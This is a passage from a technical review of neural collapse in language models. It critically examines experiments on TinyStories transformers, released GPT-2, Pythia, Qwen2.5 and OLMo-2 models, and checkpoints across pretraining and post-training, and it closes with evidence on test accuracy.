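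The network's activations can also depart from the random laws while the bulk stays intact. As the first section described, changing each of a neuron's weights by 0.0001 in the direction of its input moves the neuron's weighted sum by a full standard deviation. If all 10,000 neurons in the layer change this way for the same input, the change to the matrix has a single nonzero singular value of 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1. In random-matrix theory, such an addition creates an outlier only if its singular value exceeds 1. The spectrum would therefore look unchanged, even though the layer's response to that input had changed by about its original size. With changes of 0.0003 per weight, an outlier would appear at about 3.3.

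The bulk that remains after training may come from gradient updates rather than from the starting weights. The decoupled weight decay in the first section's example would shrink the starting weights to 0.005% of their original size after 100,000 steps. If a matrix from such a run still has a sizable random-looking bulk, gradient updates must have created it.

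## Language models trained as experiments

Most of the evidence for neural collapse comes from image classifiers, but a language model is a classifier too. At each position in a text, it assigns a logit to every token in its vocabulary, and training lowers the cross-entropy of the token that comes next. The preceding text (the context) takes the place of the image, and the next token is its class. The class mean of "dog", for example, is the average feature vector over all contexts followed by "dog".

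### Why the usual conditions fail

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions that normally accompany neural collapse. Language modeling violates all of them:

- A simplex of C classes needs at least C − 1 feature dimensions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 about 128,000, far more than their numbers of dimensions.
- The classes should be equally large, but some tokens are much more common than others.
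- Similar inputs should have the same label, but the same words can continue in several ways.
- Training should go on long after the network fits its data, but most language models see their training text only once or a few times.

A language model of any size cannot reach full collapse if the same context can be followed by different tokens, because the network must give that context the same features whichever token follows. The same is true of identical pictures that have different labels.

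Ambiguity also keeps the loss well above zero. More than half of the stories in TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in about three quarters of these. A model that sees only those four words will mispredict the next token at least a quarter of the time, and its average cross-entropy on that token cannot fall below 0.56.

### A grid of small models

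Wu and Papyan were the first to systematically test for neural collapse in next-token prediction. They trained transformers on TinyStories, a dataset of stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated using about 1,500 words that a child might know. The training set contains 470 million tokens, of which 29,233 are distinct. Each distinct token occurs about 16,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000.

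Wu and Papyan trained language models with 30 combinations of depth and width, ranging from 1 to 12 layers, from 64 to 1,024 dimensions, and from 3.4 million to 205 million parameters. They trained each combination for 1, 3 and 10 epochs, with a weight decay of 0.0005 or 0.1. Even the widest models had 28 times as many classes as dimensions.

Wu and Papyan do not name their optimizer. They adapted a Hugging Face example script that uses AdamW by default, so their weight decay was probably decoupled. At the script's default learning rate, a decay of 0.0005 would remove less than 1% of a weight's starting value in ten epochs. That would explain why the models trained with it gave results very similar to those of an earlier set trained without weight decay. A decay of 0.1 would remove up to about three quarters, and the models trained with it came closer to collapse.

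The batch size fell from 16 in the shallowest networks to 4 in the deepest, so the deepest took four times as many steps per epoch. Trends with depth may therefore partly reflect longer training. Trends with width are less confounded, because the batch size was mostly the same across widths.

### Spread, alignment and agreement

The class means were spread more evenly over the sphere in larger models and in models trained for longer. Theory predicts such spreading when there are too many classes for a simplex. Wu and Papyan measured it by scaling all centered class means to length 1, taking the logarithm of the distance between each pair, and dividing the standard deviation of these logarithms by their average. Some of the improvement with width would occur without training, because the cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of 0.125 in 64 dimensions but only 0.031 in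 1,024. The improvement with more epochs is better evidence that training contributes.

It is harder to tell whether the models moved towards a simplex, because the same ratio of standard deviation to average is misleading for angles and lengths. For the cosines between class means, the ratio rose with model size, which Wu and Papyan count as evidence against equal angles. But the average cosine had fallen to about 0.001, and dividing by a number near zero inflates the ratio. For example, if the standard deviation stayed at 0.03 while the average fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the ratio would rise from 3 to 30.

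The error goes the other way for lengths. Wu and Papyan computed the ratio from the logarithms of the lengths, and it fell as models grew. If half of the class means have length 10 and half have length 20, the ratio is 0.13. Multiplying all lengths by ten lowers it to 0.07, although the long vectors are still twice as long as the short ones. Class means did get longer with width and training, so this ratio would have fallen even if their relative lengths had not changed.

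Alignment between classifier weights and class means (NC3), measured by the average cosine between a token's weight vector and its class mean, rose with more training but showed no meaningful trend with width or depth. The cosine varied less between tokens in wider models, which Wu and Papyan call *uniform duality*, but among the longer-trained models it varied more in deeper ones. If they did use AdamW, the optimizer may be partly responsible for the poor alignment, as it was in image classifiers.

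The model's prediction matched the class with the nearest mean (NC4) far more often than chance, and more often in larger models. But the two matched on less than 40% of the validation tokens in every model, whereas in image classifiers the disagreement tends to zero.

### A variability measure that depends on scale

The trend in within-class variance (NC1) looks like the strongest of all, but the measure behind it has a flaw. For two tokens whose class means are a distance D apart, Wu and Papyan computed

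(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2D²) × 1/D²

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the average squared distances of the features from their own class means. The first factor is a standard ratio with no units. They added the second to give more weight to tokens that are hard to tell apart. As a result, doubling every activation divides the measure by four, although the classes overlap exactly as before.

Wider networks tend to have longer feature vectors because they have more coordinates. If each coordinate keeps its typical size, D² is 16 times as large at width 1,024 as at width 64. The measure then falls 16-fold with no change in how well the classes separate.

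In the 12-layer model of width 1,024 trained for ten epochs, the measure averaged 0.00018 and the class means had an average length of about 107. If the class means are nearly perpendicular, D² is about 23,000 and the standard ratio is about 4, so a typical feature vector would be about twice as far from its own class mean as two class means are from each other. The model would then be far from the almost complete collapse that 0.00018 suggests. This estimate is good only to an order of magnitude, because lengths vary between tokens and the paper describes them as "scaled" without explaining how.

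Abrahao found the problem in his own work. An earlier version of his study had reported that within-class variance improved 145-fold from the smallest to the largest Pythia model. With the standard ratio, the trend was flat or slightly reversed. He had also grouped tokens by part of speech to check that the trend did not come from his clustering method, but this control used the same measure and showed the same false trend.

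Abrahao attributes a factor of 64 to the difference in the models' widths, calculated as the square of 4,096/512. This assumes that distances grow in proportion to width. If they grow with the square root of width, as they do when each coordinate keeps its size, the factor is 8. Either way, the trend disappears under the standard ratio.

Abrahao did not remeasure the TinyStories models, so their trend may still hold, but the 2024 measurements can't establish whether within-class variance shrinks relative to the distance between classes. This is also true of the trend with longer training, since class means also grew during training. The results for spread, alignment and agreement are unaffected because they don't change when all features are multiplied by a constant.

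### Changing only the random seed

Larger models tend to have both a lower loss and different geometry, so a correlation between loss and geometry across model sizes is hard to interpret. Wu and Papyan therefore compared 21 models of the same size (two layers, width 768), each trained for one epoch with a different random seed. The seeds changed only the order of the data according to the paper's methods section, but also the starting weights according to its introduction.

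The table gives R², the share of the variance in validation loss explained by a straight-line fit to each measure. The p-value is the probability that a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance among the 21 models.

| Measure | R², 230 models of many sizes | R², 21 models of one size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-class variance | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Equal lengths | weaker | 0.03 | 0.49 |
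| Equal angles | weaker | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Even spread | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Average alignment | negligible | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Uniform duality | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Agreement with nearest mean | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

With seven tests, a cautious threshold for significance is about 0.007 instead of 0.05. Average alignment, agreement and even spread are significant at this threshold, but within-class variance is not. Average alignment is related to the loss only among models of the same size, while uniform duality is related to it only across sizes. The experiment covers one small architecture with weak weight decay, so larger models may behave differently.

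### Geometry from shared next tokens

A simplex is symmetric across classes, but people use different tokens in different ways. Wu and Papyan examined 15 words with several meanings, such as "ring" and "bank", in their largest model. Thirteen of the words had class means closer to the overall mean than average. Wu and Papyan expected this because the contexts of such words vary more, but they did not compare words of equal frequency.

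In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) adapted the unconstrained features model to contexts that different tokens can follow. They combined all occurrences of each context and recorded how often each token followed it. Most tokens in the vocabulary never follow a given context.

For the loss to be as low as possible, the logits of any two tokens that follow the context must differ by the log of the ratio of their frequencies. A token that follows three times as often as another needs a logit higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. Tokens that never follow the context should have probability zero, so their logits must keep falling relative to the others.

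As the penalty on weights and features goes to zero, the part of the logits that meets the first requirement stays finite, while the part that meets the second grows without limit. The growing part depends on which tokens follow a context but not on how often. Suppose one context is followed by a comma three times out of four and by "there" otherwise, and another context has the reverse frequencies. Their features differ by a finite amount, but the part they share keeps growing, so the angle between them shrinks to zero.

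Zhao, Behnia and colleagues approximate the final arrangement with a table that has a column for each context and a row for each token. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows the context and 0 if it doesn't. They then subtract each column's average from its entries. The cosine between two columns approximates that between the two contexts' features. With 1,000 tokens, two contexts that each allow two next tokens have a cosine of 1 if they share both, 0.50 if they share one and −0.002 if they share neither. If every context allows only one token, contexts with different tokens have a cosine of −1/(V−1) for a vocabulary of V tokens, as in an ordinary simplex.

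One experiment tested the theory on a four-layer transformer trained on a simplified version of TinyStories with 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts. Training continued until the loss was within about 0.0001 of its lower limit. The similarities between the transformer's features closely resembled the predicted pattern.

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) uses the same table to explain how categories of meaning can arise. A singular value decomposition breaks the table into patterns of decreasing strength. For sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", the strongest pattern separates animals from plants, and the next separates mammals from other animals.

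In a version of the model with squared error and small starting weights, the time needed to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its singular value, so training learns broad distinctions first. A two-layer transformer trained with cross-entropy learned in the same order. It separated animals from plants by epoch 20 and learned finer distinctions, such as whether something lives in water, between epochs 40 and 200.

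Zhao and Thrampoulidis also built tables from 10,000 short contexts taken from TinyStories and from Wikipedia text. Single patterns were mostly uninterpretable, but combinations of the five to seven strongest identified groups such as past-tense verbs, names and months. The theory assumes at least as many feature dimensions as tokens, but real language models have fewer.

### Languages with one correct label per context

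Shared next tokens can shape the features only if contexts recur, and long contexts almost never do. Most contexts in a long training text therefore have just one next token, and the theory predicts that their features are arranged by that token alone. Yet language models clearly represent similarities of meaning between contexts. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (*Structure Before Collapse*, 2026) investigated this puzzle with three synthetic languages in which every context has exactly one correct label.

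In the simplest language, each input consists of an ID number, a color and a shape. There are two colors and four shapes, which gives eight labels such as "red circle". Each color and shape appears only as one of three variants, such as "dark red" or "small circle", and each variant is a separate token. Each of the 800 training inputs has its own ID, so no context occurs twice.

As far as the loss is concerned, "red circle" is no closer to "red square" than to "blue star". To find out whether the features are, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis calculated the dot product of the features for every pair of inputs. They correlated these values with two reference patterns:

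- In the semantic pattern, the similarity of two inputs is the number of attributes they share (0, 1 or 2).
- In the label pattern, it is 1 if they have the same label and 0 otherwise, which is equivalent to a simplex for this purpose.

The transformers had one to eight layers and widths from 4 to 64, and were trained for 10,000 epochs using Adam on the full dataset. The correlation with the semantic pattern rose early, in some models to almost 1, and then declined, while the correlation with the label pattern kept increasing. In the largest model, the semantic pattern was clearly visible at epoch 30, and by the end the features had moved towards the simplex. Larger models showed both stages more strongly, so a lack of space for a simplex does not explain the early stage.

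The two patterns overlap because inputs with the same label also share both attributes, so even a perfectly collapsed network would have a correlation of 0.71 with the semantic pattern. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs with different labels, and the semantic correlation again rose early and fell later.

The second language has simple sentences in which the categories of the subject and verb together determine the category of the object. Some categories are much more common than others, so the features late in training were compared with SELI, the counterpart of the simplex for classes of unequal size. The features again matched the semantic pattern first and then moved towards the label pattern, but some similarities between different labels remained after 10,000 epochs.

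In the third language, sentences have a tree structure marked by brackets. The category of the last token depends on a token that is close in the tree but can be far away in the text. The semantic stage came later here, and traces of it were still visible at the end, especially in networks of width 8 or 16.

### Why the semantic stage comes first

The unconstrained features model cannot reproduce the early stage, because it leaves out the inputs. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis replaced each context's free feature vector with

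u = (sum of the vectors of the context's tokens) / (length of that sum)

Training adjusts each token's vector. Contexts that share a token share part of their features. Dividing each feature vector by its length imitates the normalization layer at the end of a transformer.

In the color and shape language without the variants, "red" is a single token that appears in 400 inputs, while "circle" appears in 200 and each ID in one. In the first step of gradient descent, the vector for "red" receives the sum of the gradients from its 400 inputs, while an ID's vector receives the gradient from only one. The features therefore change mainly according to color and shape. The table compares a red circle with other inputs, using the formula for the first step when the classifier weights are a fixed simplex and the initial features are nearly unrelated to the labels.

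| Second input | Attributes shared | Cosine between changes in the first step | Cosine in a simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another red circle | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Red square | 1 | 0.43 | −0.14 |
| Blue circle | 1 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Blue square | 0 | −0.71 | −0.14 |

Color has more influence than shape because each color appears in twice as many inputs as each shape. These changes would have a correlation of 0.95 with the semantic pattern and 0.61 with the label pattern.

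In a simplex, a red circle must be as far from a red square as from a blue square. Adding a vector for "red" and one for "circle" cannot produce this arrangement, so the ID vectors must correct the sum. These vectors change slowly during training because each gets a gradient from only one input. But since every input has its own ID, the model can eventually give each input any features. When all feature vectors have length 1, an input's loss is lowest when its feature vector points in the same direction as its label's weight vector, and these directions form the simplex.

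Without the division by length, this late stage does not occur. The model can then keep lowering the loss by lengthening its vectors, and the features stay semantic to the end of training.

The proofs cover only the first step and the final minimum, and they assume that gradient descent reaches that minimum. The evidence for training between these points comes from simulations, which showed both stages whether the classifier weights were fixed or trainable. The model also ignores word order, so it cannot represent the third language.

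The transformers needed thousands of passes over the same inputs to approach the simplex. Large language models see most of their text only once, so their training might end while their features are still semantic. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis leave this question open. They note that the first few tokens of a text form short contexts that do recur with different continuations, so shared next tokens could still help create semantic structure in real models.

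## Measurements of released language models

Abrahao measured how strongly categories of tokens shape the features of 14 released language models: four GPT-2, seven Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A class again consists of all contexts followed by the same token. The features of contexts in the same class differ far more from one another than the class means do. Differences between categories of tokens grow early in pretraining, then shrink, then partly return in most of the models.

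### Splitting the variance three ways

Abrahao ran each model on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and recorded the activations of the next-to-last layer. He kept only tokens that occurred at least 50 times as the next token. About 500 to 560 tokens met this condition in a short sample, and 24,000 to 26,000 in a longer one. He then sorted the class means into ten categories with the k-means algorithm, which puts each point in the category with the nearest center.

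Let token c occur n_c times, with class mean μ_c and an average squared distance σ_c² between its features and that mean. Category k has mean m_k and N_k occurrences in total, and μ_G is the overall mean. The total squared distance of all features from μ_G is exactly

Σ_c n_c σ_c² + Σ_c n_c ‖μ_c − m_k‖² + Σ_k N_k ‖m_k − μ_G‖²

where m_k in the second sum is the mean of c's own category. The first term measures how much contexts of the same token vary, the second how much tokens of the same category differ, and the third how much categories differ. Dividing each term by the total gives three shares. Multiplying all features by a constant leaves the shares unchanged, so they avoid the flaw in the variability measure that Wu and Papyan used.

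For example, suppose four equally common tokens have one-dimensional class means of 5, 1, −1 and −5, and the first two form one category and the last two another. The category means are 3 and −3, so they contribute 9 to the variance. Each token's mean is 2 away from its category mean, which contributes 4. If the features of each token also vary around their mean with a variance of 87, the shares are 87% for context, 4% for token identity and 9% for category.

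The real shares are similar. The table gives them for seven of the models, measured on the short sample.

| Model | Context within a token | Token identity within a category | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 91.4% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 79.8% | 10.5% | 9.8% |
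| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

In every model except GPT-2 XL, context accounts for 79 to 91% of the variance, token identity for 4 to 13%, and category for 4 to 12%. In GPT-2 XL, the category means lie almost on a single line, and Abrahao treats it as a degenerate case. The shares changed little on the longer sample, which has about 45 times as many tokens.

Under full neural collapse, the context share, which is the percentage of variance within classes, would be zero. In Pythia-6.9B it is 88.5%, and the ratio of within-class to between-class variance is about 7.7 (88.5/11.5). Rupa counted an image classifier as collapsed when a similar ratio fell below 0.01.

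Larger models are not consistently closer to collapse. The rank correlation between model size and category share is −0.46 across seven Pythia models, 0.80 across four GPT-2 models and −0.50 across three Qwen2.5 models. With so few models in each family, these correlations are weak evidence, but they do not support the idea that scale alone would complete the collapse.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, also found that context accounted for most of the variance. They grouped activations by the word the model had just read, rather than the next word, and by that word's grammatical class, such as noun or verb. In six Pythia and OPT models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, context accounted for 56 to 72% of the variance, the word for 19 to 38%, and the class for only 1 to 3%. Another 2 to 8% was specific to combinations of word and class, such as "walk" as a verb.

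### How much of the category share reflects real categories

A category share above zero does not prove that the class means form separate groups, because k-means divides any cloud of points into groups. When k-means splits a one-dimensional bell curve in half, the difference between the halves accounts for 64% of the variance, even though the curve has no separate groups. If the points were split in half at random, the difference would account for almost none.

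Researchers have often taken such a gap between k-means categories and shuffled ones as evidence of learned structure. Abrahao repeated the comparison on random Gaussian points with the same covariance as the class means. On the short sample, shuffling multiplied the ratio of spread within categories to distance between them by 20 to 31 in the real models and by 12 to 25 for the Gaussian points. Across both samples, the factor for the Gaussian points was 57 to 92% of the factor for the real models. This control is strict, since real categories would also shape the covariance that the Gaussian points copy.

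Categories that don't come from clustering are better evidence. When Abrahao grouped tokens by part of speech, context still dominated and the categories' share was small. He also reports that untrained models have about a tenth as much category structure as trained ones. The difference was larger for OLMo-2, a model discussed below, whose category share grew from 0.2% to about 11%. But the Pythia models started at about 3% and mostly ended between 5% and 11%, so part of their final share could have existed without training.

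### Why a category cannot shrink to a point

Suppose that "he" and "she" form a category. Given that the next token is one of the two, the model's probability of "he" is

q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = (w_he − w_she) · h

If all contexts in the category had the same features h, they would also have the same z and q. The model could still assign one pronoun a higher probability, but that probability could not vary among these contexts.

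The *conditional information* I measures how strongly the choice depends on the context. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between q in each context and q̄, the average of q over all contexts. This divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, here in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. If "he" has a probability of 71% in half of the contexts and 29% in the other half, I is 0.092 nats.

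Two choices with logit differences z and z′ can differ only by a limited amount:

divergence ≤ (z − z′)²/8

*Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023) proves an equivalent inequality as part of Hoeffding's lemma. The 8 appears because the second derivative of the divergence with respect to the logit difference is at most 1/4, and integrating twice multiplies this bound by 1/2.

Now compare the choice in every context with a single reference, the choice at the average logit difference z̄. The average divergence from any fixed reference is at least I, because q̄ is the reference that makes this average smallest. So I is at most the average of (z − z̄)²/8, which means that

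Var(z) ≥ 8I

A choice that depends on context by 0.1 nats therefore requires a logit variance of at least 0.8. In the example with 71% and 29%, z is 0.9 in half of the contexts and −0.9 in the other half, so its variance is 0.81, slightly above the 0.73 required in that example.

Abrahao's own proof gives a weaker bound, Var(z) ≥ 16q̄(1 − q̄)I. The factor in front of I is 4 if both tokens are equally common and 1.44 if one makes up 90% of the cases. If I is 0.1 nats, the variance must be at least 0.4 in the first case and 0.14 in the second.

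The variance of z comes from the features. It cannot exceed the total feature variance D within the category times the squared distance between the two weight vectors, so

D ≥ 8I / ‖w_he − w_she‖²

0.1 nats requires a feature variance of at least 0.2 if the weight vectors are 2 apart, and at least 0.002 if they are 20 apart. Longer classifier weights lower this information floor, but never to zero.

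Abrahao proved the floor for two tokens and left the general case as a conjecture. He expected the constant to shrink roughly with the square of the number of tokens, which would make it 10,000 to 100,000 times weaker for a category of 500. But *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proves the divergence bound for any number of options, with the gap between the largest and the smallest change in the logits in place of z − z′. Repeating the argument above with this version gives

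D ≥ 2I/R²

where R is the length of the longest weight vector in the category after subtracting the category's average weight vector. This proves the conjecture, with a constant that does not depend on the number of tokens.

The floor does not justify the title of Abrahao's paper, *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, because it applies to categories, not to single tokens. If all contexts followed by "he" shared one feature vector and all contexts followed by "she" shared another, both tokens would have collapsed completely in the sense of NC1. With logit differences of 5 and −5, the conditional information would be 0.65 nats and the variance 25, well above the floor of 5.2. The same context can continue in several ways, which keeps single tokens from collapsing.

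### Token spread and conditional information

Abrahao then tested whether class means are further apart in categories with more conditional information, where the choice between tokens depends more on context. He used GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and grouped tokens by part of speech or by k-means into 10, 20 or 50 categories. The rank correlation was positive in all 16 combinations of model and grouping, ranging from 0.39 to 0.75 with ten categories and from 0.58 to 0.85 with more. For the pooled results with 50 categories, the correlation was 0.755 after controlling for the category's frequency, its number of tokens and the evenness of their frequencies. The correlation was also positive in all 12 further combinations on the longer sample.

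Neither the total variance within a category nor the variance between contexts of the same token showed a consistent relation to conditional information. The information floor therefore doesn't explain why context accounts for 79 to 91% of the variance. Features have to help predict all tokens, so they can differ between contexts for many reasons unrelated to the choice within one category.

The correlation could be circular because the estimate of conditional information comes from the model's own logits. Abrahao replaced this estimate with one from word counts and still found a correlation of 0.68. One model's conditional information also predicted another model's token spread across parts of speech in all 12 pairings, with a median correlation of 0.76. The relation also appeared with categories from the dictionary WordNet and on text from the Pile, the Pythia models' training data. At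 the last layer, it held in all four models except GPT-2.

These checks make the correlation credible, but one would expect it even without the floor. The class means of "he" and "she" can differ only if the features carry some information about which word comes next, because otherwise the features before both words would have the same distribution and therefore the same mean.

Abrahao also tested the two-token bound directly on 286 pairs of tokens. It held for every pair, as a proved inequality must. The median logit variance was 21 times his floor, or at most about 10 times the stronger floor of 8I, so the information requirement only loosely constrains the actual spread.

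Choices within categories matter for prediction. The cross-entropy is exactly the sum of the loss from predicting the category and the loss from predicting the token within it. With ten categories, the within-category loss made up 59 to 64% of the total on the short sample and 73 to 75% with the larger vocabulary.

### Weight decay and the size of categories

The theory also predicts which categories should have long mean vectors. Weight decay penalizes the squared length of every token's weight vector. If category k has |S_k| distinct tokens with average weight vector w̄_k, the sum of these penalties is

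Σ_k |S_k| ‖w̄_k‖² + Σ_c ‖w_c − w̄_k‖²

A long average vector therefore adds more to the weight decay penalty when its category has many tokens, however rare those tokens are. Suppose two categories have 100 and 300 tokens, and their average weight vectors must differ by 4 along some direction. Values of 2 and −2 give a penalty of 400 × 4 = 1,600. Values of 3 and −1 give 100 × 9 + 300 × 1 = 1,200, which is the minimum. With two categories, the lengths are inversely proportional to the numbers of tokens. With more categories, those with more tokens usually still have shorter average vectors in Abrahao's solution for very weak weight decay, but the lengths are no longer exactly inversely proportional.

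This differs from the earlier result for unequal classes, where larger classes have longer weight vectors. In that result, size meant the number of examples in a class, and each class had one weight vector to penalize, whereas here size means the number of distinct tokens in a class, and each token has its own weight vector.

Categories with more tokens tended to have shorter average weight vectors in all 24 combinations of four models, three numbers of categories and two text samples. The median rank correlation was −0.54, and −0.50 after controlling for how often the category occurs. The two-category theory predicts that doubling the number of tokens halves the length, but the measured slopes correspond to a reduction of only 2 to 22%.

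Averaging could produce the same order without weight decay. The average of n unrelated random vectors has a length proportional to 1/√n, so doubling n would shorten it by about 29%. Shuffling the tokens among categories of the same sizes would show how much of the effect in the weights comes from averaging.

Abrahao ran a control of this kind for the features. In all 14 models, more frequent categories had mean feature vectors closer to the overall mean, with an average rank correlation of −0.61. Shuffled categories with the same sizes and similar token frequencies gave −0.44, so most of the effect arises because common tokens have class means near the center. He found no evidence of a predicted pattern in the angles beyond what this control reproduced. He also notes that only training runs with different weight decay could show that weight decay causes this order.

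### The course of pretraining

Intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, show when the categories develop. Abrahao kept the categories fixed and calculated the three shares at each checkpoint. In the Pythia models, the category share stayed at about 3% for the first 16 steps, rose severalfold between steps 32 and 64, and peaked at 15 to 21% within the first thousand steps. It then fell to about 6% by steps 4,000 to 32,000. In four of the six model sizes with usable checkpoints, it later rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. In Pythia-6.9B it rose by only 12%, and in Pythia-1B it ended at 4.6% without recovering.

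The context share moved the other way, dropping to 66–68% around the peak and later rising above 83%. The loss on new text improved throughout, so a language model could improve without becoming more collapsed.

Pythia-2.8B is missing because a download error returned the final model for every checkpoint, which produced an unnaturally flat curve that revealed the error. For a second model family, OLMo-2 with one billion parameters, Abrahao verified that all 14 checkpoints differed and set four criteria before analyzing them. The category share rose from 0.2% at the start to 20.1% after about one billion tokens of training text, then fell to 8.3% after 21 billion. It was 12.4% after 1.3 trillion tokens and 10.8% after 4 trillion. The results met three criteria. The fourth required the spread within categories, relative to the distance between them, to grow by at least 30% after its early minimum,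 but it grew by 21%.

The choice of categories could exaggerate the recovery. Abrahao used k-means to pick categories that separate the class means of the final checkpoint, so they should fit late checkpoints better than checkpoints from the middle of training. When the categories were parts of speech, which do not have this advantage, the OLMo-2 share still peaked at 12.8%, fell to 5.0% and recovered to 8.4%.

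Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, also found that geometry reverses direction while the loss keeps falling. They measured the effective rank of the last layer's features,

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th principal direction. Ten directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 10. If one of them has 91% of the variance and the other nine have 1% each, it is only 1.65.

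In Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with up to 7 billion, the effective rank dropped while the learning rate ramped up, then grew two- to threefold, and later fell again. During the growth, the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training text. Accuracy on factual questions rose mostly during the second fall in rank.

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a small linear model trained with cross-entropy. The final contraction disappeared if all classes were equally common or if there were at least as many feature dimensions as classes. Unequal class frequencies and too few dimensions are also two reasons language models do not meet the usual conditions for neural collapse.

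Effective rank and category share measure different things. Effective rank doesn't depend on which token comes next, so it could rise because contexts with the same next token spread out or because the class means do. The early drop in rank and the early peak in category share both suggest that a few broad distinctions dominate at first, but no one has compared the two measures on the same checkpoints.

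The directions in which a model's features vary most can be less useful than the rest. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten highest-variance directions of Pythia-1B's features, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 84% to 23%. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 85%.

The partial recovery also differs from the result in the synthetic languages, where semantic structure faded as the features moved towards the simplex. OLMo-2 was not trained thousands of times on the same unambiguous inputs, so this difference does not refute the synthetic results. The choice of layer may also matter, because Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis found that the label pattern was strongest near the output, while semantic structure could remain visible in earlier layers.

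### Larger and post-trained models

Abrahao's measurements use English text and one layer of models that are small by current standards. They do not include models after post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Studies of larger or post-trained models mostly measure other aspects of the geometry, so they don't show whether the three shares would stay the same.

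In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they trained a linear correction that lets the model's final readout predict the next token from that layer, and they tracked how the directions used by this correction change with depth. They distinguish three phases. The effective rank of the activations grows over the first fifth of the layers, on average, then stays roughly constant, and falls over the last fifth as the activations align with the classifier weights. Deeper models mainly have a longer middle phase. The next-to-last layer, which Abrahao measured, belongs to the final phase, so his shares may not apply to the first four fifths of a network.

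Post-training can raise or lower effective rank. Li and colleagues tracked Tülu 3.1, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Effective rank rose during fine-tuning on example answers and during training on pairs of better and worse answers. It fell during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. That last stage made the model solve more competition problems within 16 attempts but fewer within 256.

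*Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite effect for fine-tuning. In one model family, effective rank as a fraction of the number of dimensions fell from 0.74 to 0.58 over four successive stages of fine-tuning on instructions, mathematics, code and safety. The main models had only 1.1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and most runs trained small additions to the weights instead of the full network. The paper is also inconsistent in places. For example, the text describes the score on the trained tasks as rising at every stage, but a table shows it dropping from 67.5 to 66.9 after the code stage.

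Results for categories of meaning also vary between models. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) measured how well activations separate texts about different emotions, before and after instruction tuning. It used the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated groups and about 0 for overlapping ones. The score rose from 0.044 to 0.091 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but fell from 0.089 to 0.038 in a Gemma model with 9 billion. All four values are close to zero, so the emotions overlapped heavily in both models.

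In *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured neural collapse in versions of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned to reduce gender bias. All three fine-tuning methods made the alignment between classifier weights and class means more uniform for 425 gender-related words. The other properties of neural collapse improved in some cases and worsened in others. Across the whole vocabulary, one method made the alignment less uniform. Fine-tuning can therefore change one property of neural collapse for a small group of words without moving the whole model towards collapse.

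The direction in which pretraining changes geometry also varies between models. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) followed seven checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and eleven of Apertus 8B. Accuracy rose in both models, but the study's geometric measure, averaged over layers, fell in OLMo 3 and rose in Apertus, with reversals in both.

*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) found that state-space models, which carry information forward in a running memory instead of using attention, have a higher effective rank than transformers of the same size in all but the final layers. In Jamba2, which combines the two designs, effective rank dropped at the attention layers and recovered in the state-space layers that followed.

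## Whether collapse goes with better performance on new data

Neural collapse is a pattern in how a network represents its training examples, but people use networks on new examples. Test accuracy usually rises a little while collapse develops, though experiments that suppress collapse give little sign that it causes the rise. Whether collapse makes features more useful for other tasks depends on which data have collapsed.

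### Accuracy and robustness in the terminal phase

Papyan and colleagues measured test accuracy when training error first reached zero and again at the last epoch, for all 21 pairs of dataset and network family. Accuracy rose in 18 pairs. Across all 21, the median gain was 0.35 percentage points and the average was 0.50. The largest gain was 3.0 points, for a DenseNet on STL-10. Accuracy fell in the other three pairs, by 0.6 points for a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, 1.0 for a ResNet on ImageNet and 2.7 for a DenseNet on ImageNet.

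These gains are small. On CIFAR-10, 0.35 points is 35 of the 10,000 test images. The comparison also favors the last epoch, because Papyan and colleagues chose the learning rate with the lowest test error at that epoch.

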